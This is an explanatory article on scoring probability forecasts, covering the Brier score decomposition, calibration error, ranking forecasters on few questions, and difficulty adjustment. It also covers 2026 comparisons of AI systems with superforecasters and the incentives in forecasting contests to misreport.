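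If the same forecaster says 95% and 5% instead, the groups are the same, so discrimination stays at 0.09, but each stated probability is 15 points too extreme. Miscalibration rises to 0.15² = 0.0225, and the score rises to 0.1825. The table also includes a forecaster who says 50% every time and one who reverses the original numbers, saying 20% for the likely events and 80% for the unlikely ones.

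| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% and 80%, reversed | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell one question from another. The reversed forecaster has a very poor score but full discrimination. Anyone who noticed the reversal could swap the numbers back and get a score of 0.16.

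This suggests a simpler way to read the terms, which Siegert worked out in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. We replace each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it, and score these recalibrated forecasts as well. Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the score, which is 0.1825 − 0.16 = 0.0225 for the forecaster who said 95% and 5%. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the score from always forecasting the base rate, 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Uncertainty is the base-rate score, 0.25.

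The same subtractions work for other scores, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived a split of this kind for every proper score. Under the log score, the 95–5 forecasts score 0.640, the recalibrated ones 0.500 and the base rate 0.693. Miscalibration is therefore 0.140 and discrimination 0.193. Overconfidence cancels a quarter of the benefit of discrimination under the Brier score and almost three quarters of it under the log score. (Researchers have applied such splits to trained language models too, as a later section describes.)

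### Does a lower score mean better calibration?

The Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration, though many people read it as a measure of calibration alone. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, once made this mistake in its entry for the score, *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss*, which stated that a lower score meant better calibrated predictions. The library's current guide, *Probability calibration*, correctly states that a model with a lower score may be worse calibrated but discriminate much better. In the table, the forecaster who said 95% and 5% has a better score but worse calibration than the one who always said 50%.

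The mistake still appears in recent research. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the Brier score among calibration metrics and equates low scores with good calibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, though it adds that the score also reflects accuracy. A score of 0 does imply perfect calibration, but the forecasters in the table who scored 0.16 and 0.25 are also perfectly calibrated.

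Medical researchers make related mistakes, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) uses simulated patients to explain them. Each simulated patient's true risk is known, so Hoessly could score perfect forecasts, meaning ones that match the true risks exactly. These scored about 0.17 when the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score near 0 would be suspicious in most medical settings, because it requires near-certainty about almost every patient.

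Hoessly then added errors to the perfect forecasts in two ways. One set was 10 points too high for every patient, and the other was 10 points too high or too low at random. Both scored 0.176, against 0.166 for the perfect forecasts, so the total score does not distinguish them. But the average forecast in the first set was about 10 points above the share of patients who had the event, while in the second set the two agreed. In Murphy's terms, the constant error is pure miscalibration. The random error mostly reduces discrimination, since it gives patients with different risks the same forecast, and their average risk still matches that forecast except near 0% and 100%. A doctor could correct the first set by subtracting 10 points, but no such adjustment would correct the second.

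Comparing scores across different sets of questions is another common error. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis and smoking, based on a survey in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Osteoporosis forecasts that were 10 points too high scored 0.064, while perfect smoking forecasts scored worse, at 0.168. Most of this difference comes from the uncertainty term. The comparison can mislead even when the base rates match. When both were 50%, forecasts with errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179 where the true risks were spread evenly, while perfect forecasts scored 0.200 where the true risks were closer to 50%.

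### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning developers often measure calibration separately, with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they take the gap between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |q̄_b − o_b|,

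where b runs over the bins. This resembles Murphy's miscalibration term, with absolute gaps in place of squared ones. The forecaster who said 95% and 5% has an ECE of 0.15.

The forecaster who said 80% and 20% and the one who always said 50% both have an ECE of 0, although only the first is useful. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, cautions against relying on ECE, since a classifier can ignore its inputs, assign the same probabilities to everything and still get a perfect score. A very high ECE does show that the stated probabilities are wrong, but a low one is weak evidence that the forecasts are good.

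ECE can also be worse for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities than for one whose forecasts are uninformative. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which every event has a different true probability, between one third and two thirds. If each distinct forecast forms its own group, a forecaster who reports these probabilities has one event in each group. The frequency in every group is then 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% every time has a single group, and on 100 questions can expect an ECE of about 0.04.

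Wider bins shrink this difference but do not reverse it. For any set of outcomes, replacing all the forecasts with their average can't increase the ECE, because overestimates and underestimates cancel when all the forecasts are in one bin. According to Hartline and colleagues, the same is true of every calibration measure known before theirs. A doctor assessed by such a measure would have a reason to give every patient the same risk estimate.

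For each cut-off between 0 and 1, their alternative adds up the errors, forecast minus outcome, separately for the forecasts below it and those above it. It squares the two sums, adds the squares and divides by the square of the number of questions. The score is the average of this result over all cut-offs. Its expected value is an amount the forecaster cannot influence plus a term that is never negative and is zero for the true probabilities, so honest forecasting minimizes the expected score for much the same reason as under the Brier score. But the score still measures calibration, so on a large number of questions it also approaches zero for a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

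### How the bins change the answer

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If a forecaster gives a 72% chance to events that happen 78% of the time, and a 78% chance to an equal number of events that happen 72% of the time, a bin from 70% to 80% shows no gap, because its average forecast and observed frequency are both 75%.

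Without bins, a tiny change in the forecasts can greatly change the ECE. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) illustrates this with two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecaster who says 50% for both has an ECE of 0, but one who says 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second has an ECE of 0.499. The Brier score barely changes, from 0.250 to 0.249.

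With few bins, more errors cancel, but with many, each bin contains few forecasts and its frequency is mostly noise. The number of bins matters more in some cases than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found a relative difference of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly gave a few round values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many answers to another bin. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on models that label parts of an image, the ranking of methods was the same with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes bins that hold equal numbers of forecasts and have less bias than bins of equal width.

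Murphy's terms have the same weakness, because the original formula groups forecasts by their exact values. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed that the three terms may not add up to the score when a bin contains different forecasts. Two more terms are then needed, one for the spread of forecasts within each bin and one for how well that spread follows the outcomes. They used 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin, miscalibration and discrimination are both zero and the three terms add up to 0.25.

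Grouping by exact values also fails when every forecast is different. Each group then contains one question, so the formula gives the forecaster the highest possible discrimination and attributes the whole score to miscalibration. One remedy is to let the data determine the groups through isotonic regression, which finds the frequencies that best fit the outcomes while never assigning a lower frequency to a higher forecast. The CORP method in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses this approach, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) states Murphy's identity for isotonic regression without bins.

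### Skill relative to the base rate

Since the uncertainty term differs between sets of questions, forecasters often report a skill score, which is the proportional improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score)/(Brier score of the reference).

If the reference forecast is always the base rate, its score equals the uncertainty term. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) uses this to write skill in Murphy's terms as (discrimination − miscalibration)/uncertainty. Skill is positive only when discrimination exceeds miscalibration, which is the condition for a useful forecast in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013). In the example, the forecaster who said 80% and 20% has a skill of 36%. Saying 95% and 5% instead lowers it to 27%, always saying 50% gives 0%, and swapping the 80% and 20% gives −108%. Brier's own forecaster,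 with a score of 0.19 against 0.42 for the base rate, has a skill of 55% on either scale of the Brier score, because the scale factor cancels in the division.

A forecaster reaches 100% skill only by being certain and right every time, so even the true probabilities can have low skill. In Hoessly's simulations, they scored better than the base rate by 0.083 (a skill of about 33%) where the risks were spread evenly, by 0.026 (13%) for smoking and by 0.011 (17%) for osteoporosis. A low skill score may therefore mean that the forecaster is poor or that nobody could have done much better. In samples of 300 patients, the true probabilities also scored worse than the observed base rate by chance 2% to 6% of the time, depending on the setting.

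Skill also depends on the choice of reference forecast. Siegert points out that the base rate is often too easy to beat when the data have a trend or a seasonal pattern. In forecasts of average European summer temperatures, the forecasting system had an error (CRPS) of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the long-term distribution of temperatures and 0.179 for a forecast based on the previous summer. The system's skill is thus 36% against the first reference but 23% against the second.

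Dividing by the reference score can also make the result improper. If the base rate comes from the same questions, the denominator depends on the outcomes, and some sets of outcomes count for more than others. A forecaster may then expect a higher skill score from a dishonest report. Murphy showed that this problem disappears as the number of questions grows, and it doesn't arise if the base rate comes from earlier data.

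### As sharp as calibration allows

In 2007, Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery gave forecasters the widely quoted advice to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (Pal, 2009) quotes their definition of sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts, which does not depend on the outcomes. For example, forecasts of 95% and 5% are sharper than forecasts of 80% and 20%.

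For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the advice follows from Murphy's formula. If a forecaster is calibrated, every stated probability equals the frequency of the event in its group, so discrimination equals the variance of the forecasts. The score is then uncertainty minus that variance, so among calibrated forecasters, the one whose forecasts are more spread out scores better. The principle is harder to prove for forecasts of numerical quantities, and Pal proved a weak form of it.

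The calibration condition prevents forecasters from getting sharper just by exaggerating. The forecaster who said 80% and 20% can improve only by finding information that splits the groups. Suppose new evidence lets the forecaster divide the 50 likely events into 30 given 90%, of which 27 happen, and 20 given 65%, of which 13 happen, and divide the unlikely events in the same way. Discrimination rises from 0.09 to 0.105, miscalibration stays at 0, and the score falls from 0.16 to 0.145.

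## Ranking forecasters by their scores

In the last example, better evidence lowered the forecaster's score from 0.16 to 0.145. People who rank forecasters reason in the opposite direction, inferring from a lower average score that a forecaster is better. This inference is sound when the forecasters have answered enough of the same questions, but most contests offer too few.

### Why the average favours accuracy

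Suppose two forecasters answer the same question with reports q₁ and q₂. The expected Brier score of a report q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true probability. The first term is the same for both forecasters and cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so

expected score gap = (q₁ − p)² − (q₂ − p)².

Over many questions, the expected gap between two forecasters' average scores is the difference between their mean squared distances from the true probabilities. Calculating the scores requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the true probabilities. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) defines a forecaster's error as the square root of the mean squared distance. Someone with an error of 10 percentage points should beat someone with an error of 15 by an average of 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125 per question.

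Extra information helps for the same reason. Suppose Nora knows everything Omar knows and more, and each reports the probability that their own information supports. When Omar says 80%, Nora's reports vary but average 80%. Omar's expected score is then worse than Nora's by the average squared difference between their reports, which can't be negative. In the last example, the forecaster split the events given 80% into 30 given 90% and 20 given 65%. The average squared difference is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015, which is exactly the improvement in the score. But the forecaster has to use the information properly. Overreacting to it by reporting 100% and 50% would have made the score 0.015 worse, cancelling the whole gain.

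### How many questions it takes

For a single question with outcome y, the actual gap between the two scores is

(q₁ − y)² − (q₂ − y)² = (q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 2y).

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster reports 60% while another reports 70%. The first forecaster's squared error is 0.07 higher than the second's if the event happens and 0.13 lower if it doesn't, so the first forecaster's expected advantage is 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01. The two possible differences are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.1, which is ten times the expected advantage. On a single question, the less accurate forecaster has a 60% chance of scoring better.

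The standard error of the average gap over n independent questions of this kind is the standard deviation divided by √n. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they attribute it to more than chance. For a gap of 0.01, this means 0.01 = 2 × 0.098/√n, which gives n = 384, or roughly 400 questions.

| Questions | Chance that the accurate forecaster is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
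| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 400 | 98% |

Even with 400 questions, the observed gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because it varies around 0.01. Raising the chance of exceeding two standard errors to 80% takes about 770 questions.

If one forecaster reports the true probability p and the other is off by d, the expected gap between their scores reaches two standard errors after about 16p(1 − p)/d² questions. Detecting an error of 20 percentage points takes about 100 questions, and detecting an error of 5 points takes about 1,500. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed, because the expected gap shrinks with the square of the error while the noise shrinks only in proportion to it.

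These figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election may all depend on who wins, and a forecaster who misjudges the candidates will do badly on most of them. If questions come in groups of m and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 400 questions carry as much information as about 108 independent ones. For this reason, Metaculus gives special weights to some related questions in its tournaments for AI systems, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

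### Who wins a large tournament

The more contestants a tournament has, the more likely someone is to win by luck. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. A contestant with a 10-point error reported a probability 10 points too high or too low on each question, at random. Between two contestants, the more accurate one usually won. A contestant with a 10-point error beat one with a 15-point error 78% of the time and one with a 20-point error 92% of the time.

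Aldous simulated a tournament of 300 contestants whose errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

To see why, take a simpler case in which all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a total of exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26 with a standard deviation of about 1, which gives them around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With hundreds of inaccurate contestants, a few will happen to err towards the actual outcome on most questions, and Aldous expects a winning total of around 23. The best forecasters can't get lucky this way because they all submit nearly the same numbers.

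The result is less extreme when no forecaster is close to the true probabilities. When errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though less often than one would guess. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a real field probably contains fewer lucky combinations than the simulated one.

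*WOMAC* (2025), which proposes another way to run prediction competitions, cites Aldous to argue that giving the prize to the best total score is inefficient when outcomes are noisy. It can also tempt contestants to misreport their forecasts, as the next section explains. Repeated success in tournaments is much better evidence of skill than a single win. The superforecasters earned their name that way. Researchers picked each year's top performers, put them together in teams and found that they stayed accurate on hundreds of new questions.

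### Different questions and different dates

All of this assumes that the forecasters answered the same questions. If they didn't, the questions can easily affect the scores more than the forecasters do. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) split the variation in the Brier scores of seven language models and attributed 85.2% of it to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, but the difference between the two shares is large.

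The base rate alone can shift a score, as the osteoporosis and smoking forecasts showed. So can timing, because events are easier to forecast the day before a deadline than six months before it. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If superforecasters had been scored only on their 300-day forecasts and ordinary forecasters only on their 60-day forecasts, the two groups would have looked equally good.

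Even when forecasters answer the same questions, their ranking may not reflect what a reader values. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the coin tosses, for an average score of 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.1. The second ranks higher because its average squared error is lower, although many users would pay more for the first.

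Using the same questions for both forecasters also reduces noise, because an unlucky run of outcomes affects both their scores. In the 60% and 70% example, the forecasters would need about 1,900 questions each if they answered separate sets, five times as many as on a shared set. They would need that many even if every question had the same true probability, and more if the questions varied in difficulty.

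### Adjusting for difficulty

Forecasters who join a benchmark two years apart can't answer the same questions, so its organisers have to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from the forecasters' scores. The simplest estimate is somebody else's score on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's forecast, which is the median of the previous 11 forecasts from different people.

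ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. It has two types. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and dataset questions come from templates filled with data such as share prices or counts of riots. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for the adjustment:

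adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

The last term only puts the results back on a familiar scale. Subtracting a number the forecaster can't influence doesn't change which report has the best expected score, so the adjusted score stays proper.

For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% scores 0.36, which is 0.13 better than the market.

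Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from all the forecasters' scores. Suppose people scored 0.08 on a set of questions from 2024, and a new model scored 0.11 on a set from 2026. An older model answered both sets, scoring 0.13 on the 2024 set and 0.17 on the 2026 set. This suggests that the 2026 questions were harder by 0.04, so the new model would have scored about 0.07 on the 2024 set, slightly better than the people. The institute's method, two-way fixed effects, makes this adjustment for all forecasters and questions at once. It assigns a number to each forecaster and each question, chosen so that the sum of a forecaster's number and a question's number best fits the observed scores.

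The chain of comparisons linking two forecasters can be long. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives October 2025 leaderboard scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though the two had answered no questions in common.

The method also assumes that a harder question is harder by the same amount for everybody. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this assumption on 423,396 forecasts on market questions and found that it doesn't hold exactly. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. A forecaster who gets more of the hard questions therefore tends to look better than they should. The effect was only 0.0006 for the superforecasters, because their mix of questions neither helped nor hurt them much. Dominus also reports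 that in the institute's own simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

In March 2026 the institute began to publish the adjusted score as a Brier Index, the percentage scale described earlier. The formula adds back the average difficulty, which changes over time, so index values published on different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and beat the market by 0.0173 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved. Their published index on market questions still fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because the average difficulty had risen by more than a third.

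### Baseline, peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus builds its scores on the log score and turns them round so that higher is better. Its baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. For a yes-or-no question it is

baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂(probability given to what happened)),

which is 0 for a report of 50% and 100 for certainty that proves right. Easy questions bring high baseline scores, so the score has the same problem as a raw Brier average.

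The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. For each other forecaster, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities given to what happened. The average of these logarithms, times 100, is the peer score. Here are three forecasters on one question:

| Report | Baseline if it happens | Peer if it happens | Baseline if it doesn't | Peer if it doesn't |
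|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 25 | −74 | −40 |
| 60% | 26 | 1 | −32 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | −26 | 0 | 37 |

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A hard question is hard for everybody, so comparing forecasters with each other removes most of the effect of difficulty. To account for timing, Metaculus either averages the score over the life of the question or, in the "spot" version, compares everybody's forecasts at one moment.

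A peer score depends on who the other forecasters are, so scoring 20 points against casual users is a different achievement from scoring 20 against professionals. Average scores can also mislead when people choose how many questions to answer. In the spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, one entrant answered only 51 of the 297 scored questions and had an average good enough for the top five. Metaculus ranks by the sum of the scores instead, which put this entrant in 41st place.

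With only two forecasters, the peer score becomes a head-to-head score, 100 × ln(q₁/q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are now the probabilities they gave to what happened. It requires no estimate of question difficulty, but both forecasters have to answer the same questions.

### People against AI in 2026

Three comparisons from 2026 put AI systems next to strong human forecasters, and each used a different design.

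In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leader was a system from Cassi AI, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally accurate. A high value means that the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but they may be just as consistent with a modest lead for either side. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. By Dominus's August figures, Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a difference of less than half its standard error.

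Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison still used human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells their forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the institute itself lists the old human data as a caveat. The result therefore applies to the median of 39 people's forecasts from one round, and comparing forecasts made two years apart depends on the adjustment for difficulty.

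Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices. GPT-4.5, which was given the prices, had done so, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus calculated that submitting the price shown would earn an index of 70.9, and submitting the newer price from the due date would earn 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying alone doesn't account for its score. Almost no other entry scored higher than copying would. Of 527 entries tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters were each significantly better when tested individually.

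The second comparison was a public contest, the Metaculus Cup. On 5 September an AI system won it for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. All entrants could answer the same new questions, so the comparison needed no extrapolation from 2024. But Aldous's simulations give little reason to think that the winner of a single contest with so many entrants is the best forecaster in it. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in the summer.

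Three AI systems finishing in the top five is stronger evidence than one winner, but its strength depends on how many entrants were AI systems and how similar their forecasts were. The Cup also gave the most points to those who were closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results.

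Metaculus designed the third comparison, FutureEval, to test the best people directly against the best AI systems. Ten professional forecasters and the AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, the human team's forecast is the median of the professionals' probabilities, and the bot team's forecast is the median for ten leading bots. Metaculus chooses those ten by their results on a separate set of questions, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate the bot team's score.

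Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would gain 0.26 points by giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.16% instead of 60%. In the scores below, a negative number means that the professionals did better than the bots.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval |
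|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval follows from the p-value, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the professionals' true lead were 0.26 points, it would take about 600 times as many questions for that lead to reach two standard errors. So neither the summer result nor the small change since spring is enough to show who is better. The summer result does make a lead as large as the one in early 2025 very unlikely. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is almost 20 points, more than three times its standard error.

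In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which the average doesn't show. The comparison is also between teams, not individuals. In summer, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, while a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. The individual places are less reliable than the team result because they come from ranking almost 300 competitors, the situation Aldous warned about.

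The best AI systems scored close to the best people in all three comparisons, though each comparison has a weakness. ForecastBench extrapolates from old human forecasts, the Cup was a single contest with an open field, and FutureEval has too few questions to detect a small lead. Because these weaknesses differ, a large human advantage would probably have shown up in at least one of the three. By the second half of 2026, then, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on typical questions, which resolve within months.

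Less is known about how AI systems do on other kinds of questions. Nobody has yet been able to test capable systems on forecasts several years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question might ask how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The institute is preparing a new test of conditional questions. It also announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old human forecasts on ForecastBench.

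## How people respond to being paid or ranked by score

Luck can decide a forecasting contest even when everyone reports honestly, and contestants who want to win can have reasons to misreport their beliefs. Suppose Ida and Karl forecast one event for a prize that goes to the better Brier score. Both believe the chance is 70%, and Karl reports 70%. If Ida does the same, they tie and a coin toss decides the prize, so she has a 50% chance of winning. If she reports 72%, she wins whenever the event happens, which by her own estimate is a 70% chance. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.02² = 0.0004.

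Karl can reason the same way and say 74%, and the escalation stops only at 100%. Reporting 100% wins 70% of the time against any lower report and half the time against another 100%, and no other report ever does better. Both therefore end up with the even chance they started with, and the organiser learns only that they think the event is more likely than not.

### Exaggeration in contests

Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed contests between two forecasters in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes their model as one in which each forecaster values a mixture of a payment under a proper scoring rule and a bonus for beating the other. The forecasters typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. In Ida's case, a small bonus is enough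 to make this worthwhile. Saying 72% raises her chance of winning the bonus by 20 percentage points, so she gains on average if it is worth more than 0.0004/0.2 = 0.002, on a scale where the best and worst Brier scores are 1 apart. In practice she would have to guess Karl's report, which makes such a fine adjustment riskier.

Contestants with different beliefs face the same temptation. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 90%, she would raise her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

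Some contestants do this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used a simulation to estimate how much a forecaster gains by distorting forecasts. They put a forecaster who knew the true distributions into a tournament with 30 others and five questions about numerical quantities. When reporting honestly, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The benefit of distorting a single forecast was much smaller once there were about ten questions.

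They also simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions. The contestants most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who picked the question where their forecast was closest to 50% and changed that forecast to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worse than lucky unskilled ones.

### When there are many questions

Aldous wrote that honesty is best in the long run, and many organisers rely on this. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, found that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by reporting more moderate probabilities, however many questions there are. The researchers compare this to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead.

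A forecaster can sometimes improve her chance of winning a contest by reporting less confidence than she has. Suppose every question has one answer with a 90% chance of being right. Ida knows which answer it is, while Karl has no idea and always says 50%. If Ida gives each favoured answer a probability r and a share k of them turn out right, her average Brier score is k(1 − r)² + (1 − k)r², which beats Karl's 0.25 when k is greater than (r + 0.5)/2. She therefore needs more than 70% of her favoured answers to be right if she honestly reports 90%, but only more than 60% if she reports 70%. On ten questions, counting a tie as half a win, reporting 70% instead of 90% raises her chance of winning from 96% to 99%, although it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13.

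With 32 questions, she would fail to win only about one contest in 1,200 by reporting honestly, so she has very little left to gain. But in this example moderating her reports still never loses her a contest she would otherwise have won, and the organiser gets forecasts that are 20 points off. Monroe and colleagues prove a stronger result for this kind of contest. If there are at least 32 questions and her rivals are nearly honest, reporting 70% gives her a better chance of winning than any set of reports within about 4 points of her beliefs (measured by root mean squared difference). So the contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is that close to honest.

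They also show that two contestants will be nearly truthful when each is quite uncertain about how their total scores will compare and has a realistic chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%. A small improvement in the score then raises the chance of winning by a nearly constant amount, so trying to win leads to almost the same reports as trying to get the best expected score. The proof limits how far reports can stray from the contestants' true beliefs. This limit shrinks as the fourth root of the number of questions grows, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions.

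These conditions conflict, because more questions also make it clearer who is better, and then one contestant is too far ahead for the result to apply. With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which again favours exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers show less on leaderboards while a contest is running, because contestants who know they are far ahead or behind have the most reason to misreport.

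### Giving the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. When the rival forecasts are fixed, a contestant's report determines only which combinations of outcomes lead to a win. There are finitely many such combinations but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A contestant who believes one of these reports has the same chance of winning by submitting another.

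Their remedy is to let the scores set each contestant's chance of winning. For one question and n contestants, the mechanism, called ELF, turns each Brier score into a reward, 1 − (q − y)², and then holds a lottery in which

chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own reward − average reward of the others).

The contestants' chances of winning add up to 1. Contestants can't influence each other's rewards, so each has the best chance of winning when they maximise their own expected reward by reporting honestly. Ida's move from 70% to 72% would now lower her chance of winning from 50% to 49.98%. The seemingly simpler method of dividing each reward by the total of all rewards would again give contestants a reason to misreport, as dividing by the base-rate score can in a skill score.

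When there are several questions, ELF averages each contestant's chance of winning over all of them. The most accurate contestant has the best chance, but not by much. With n contestants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster loses at least 98% of the time.

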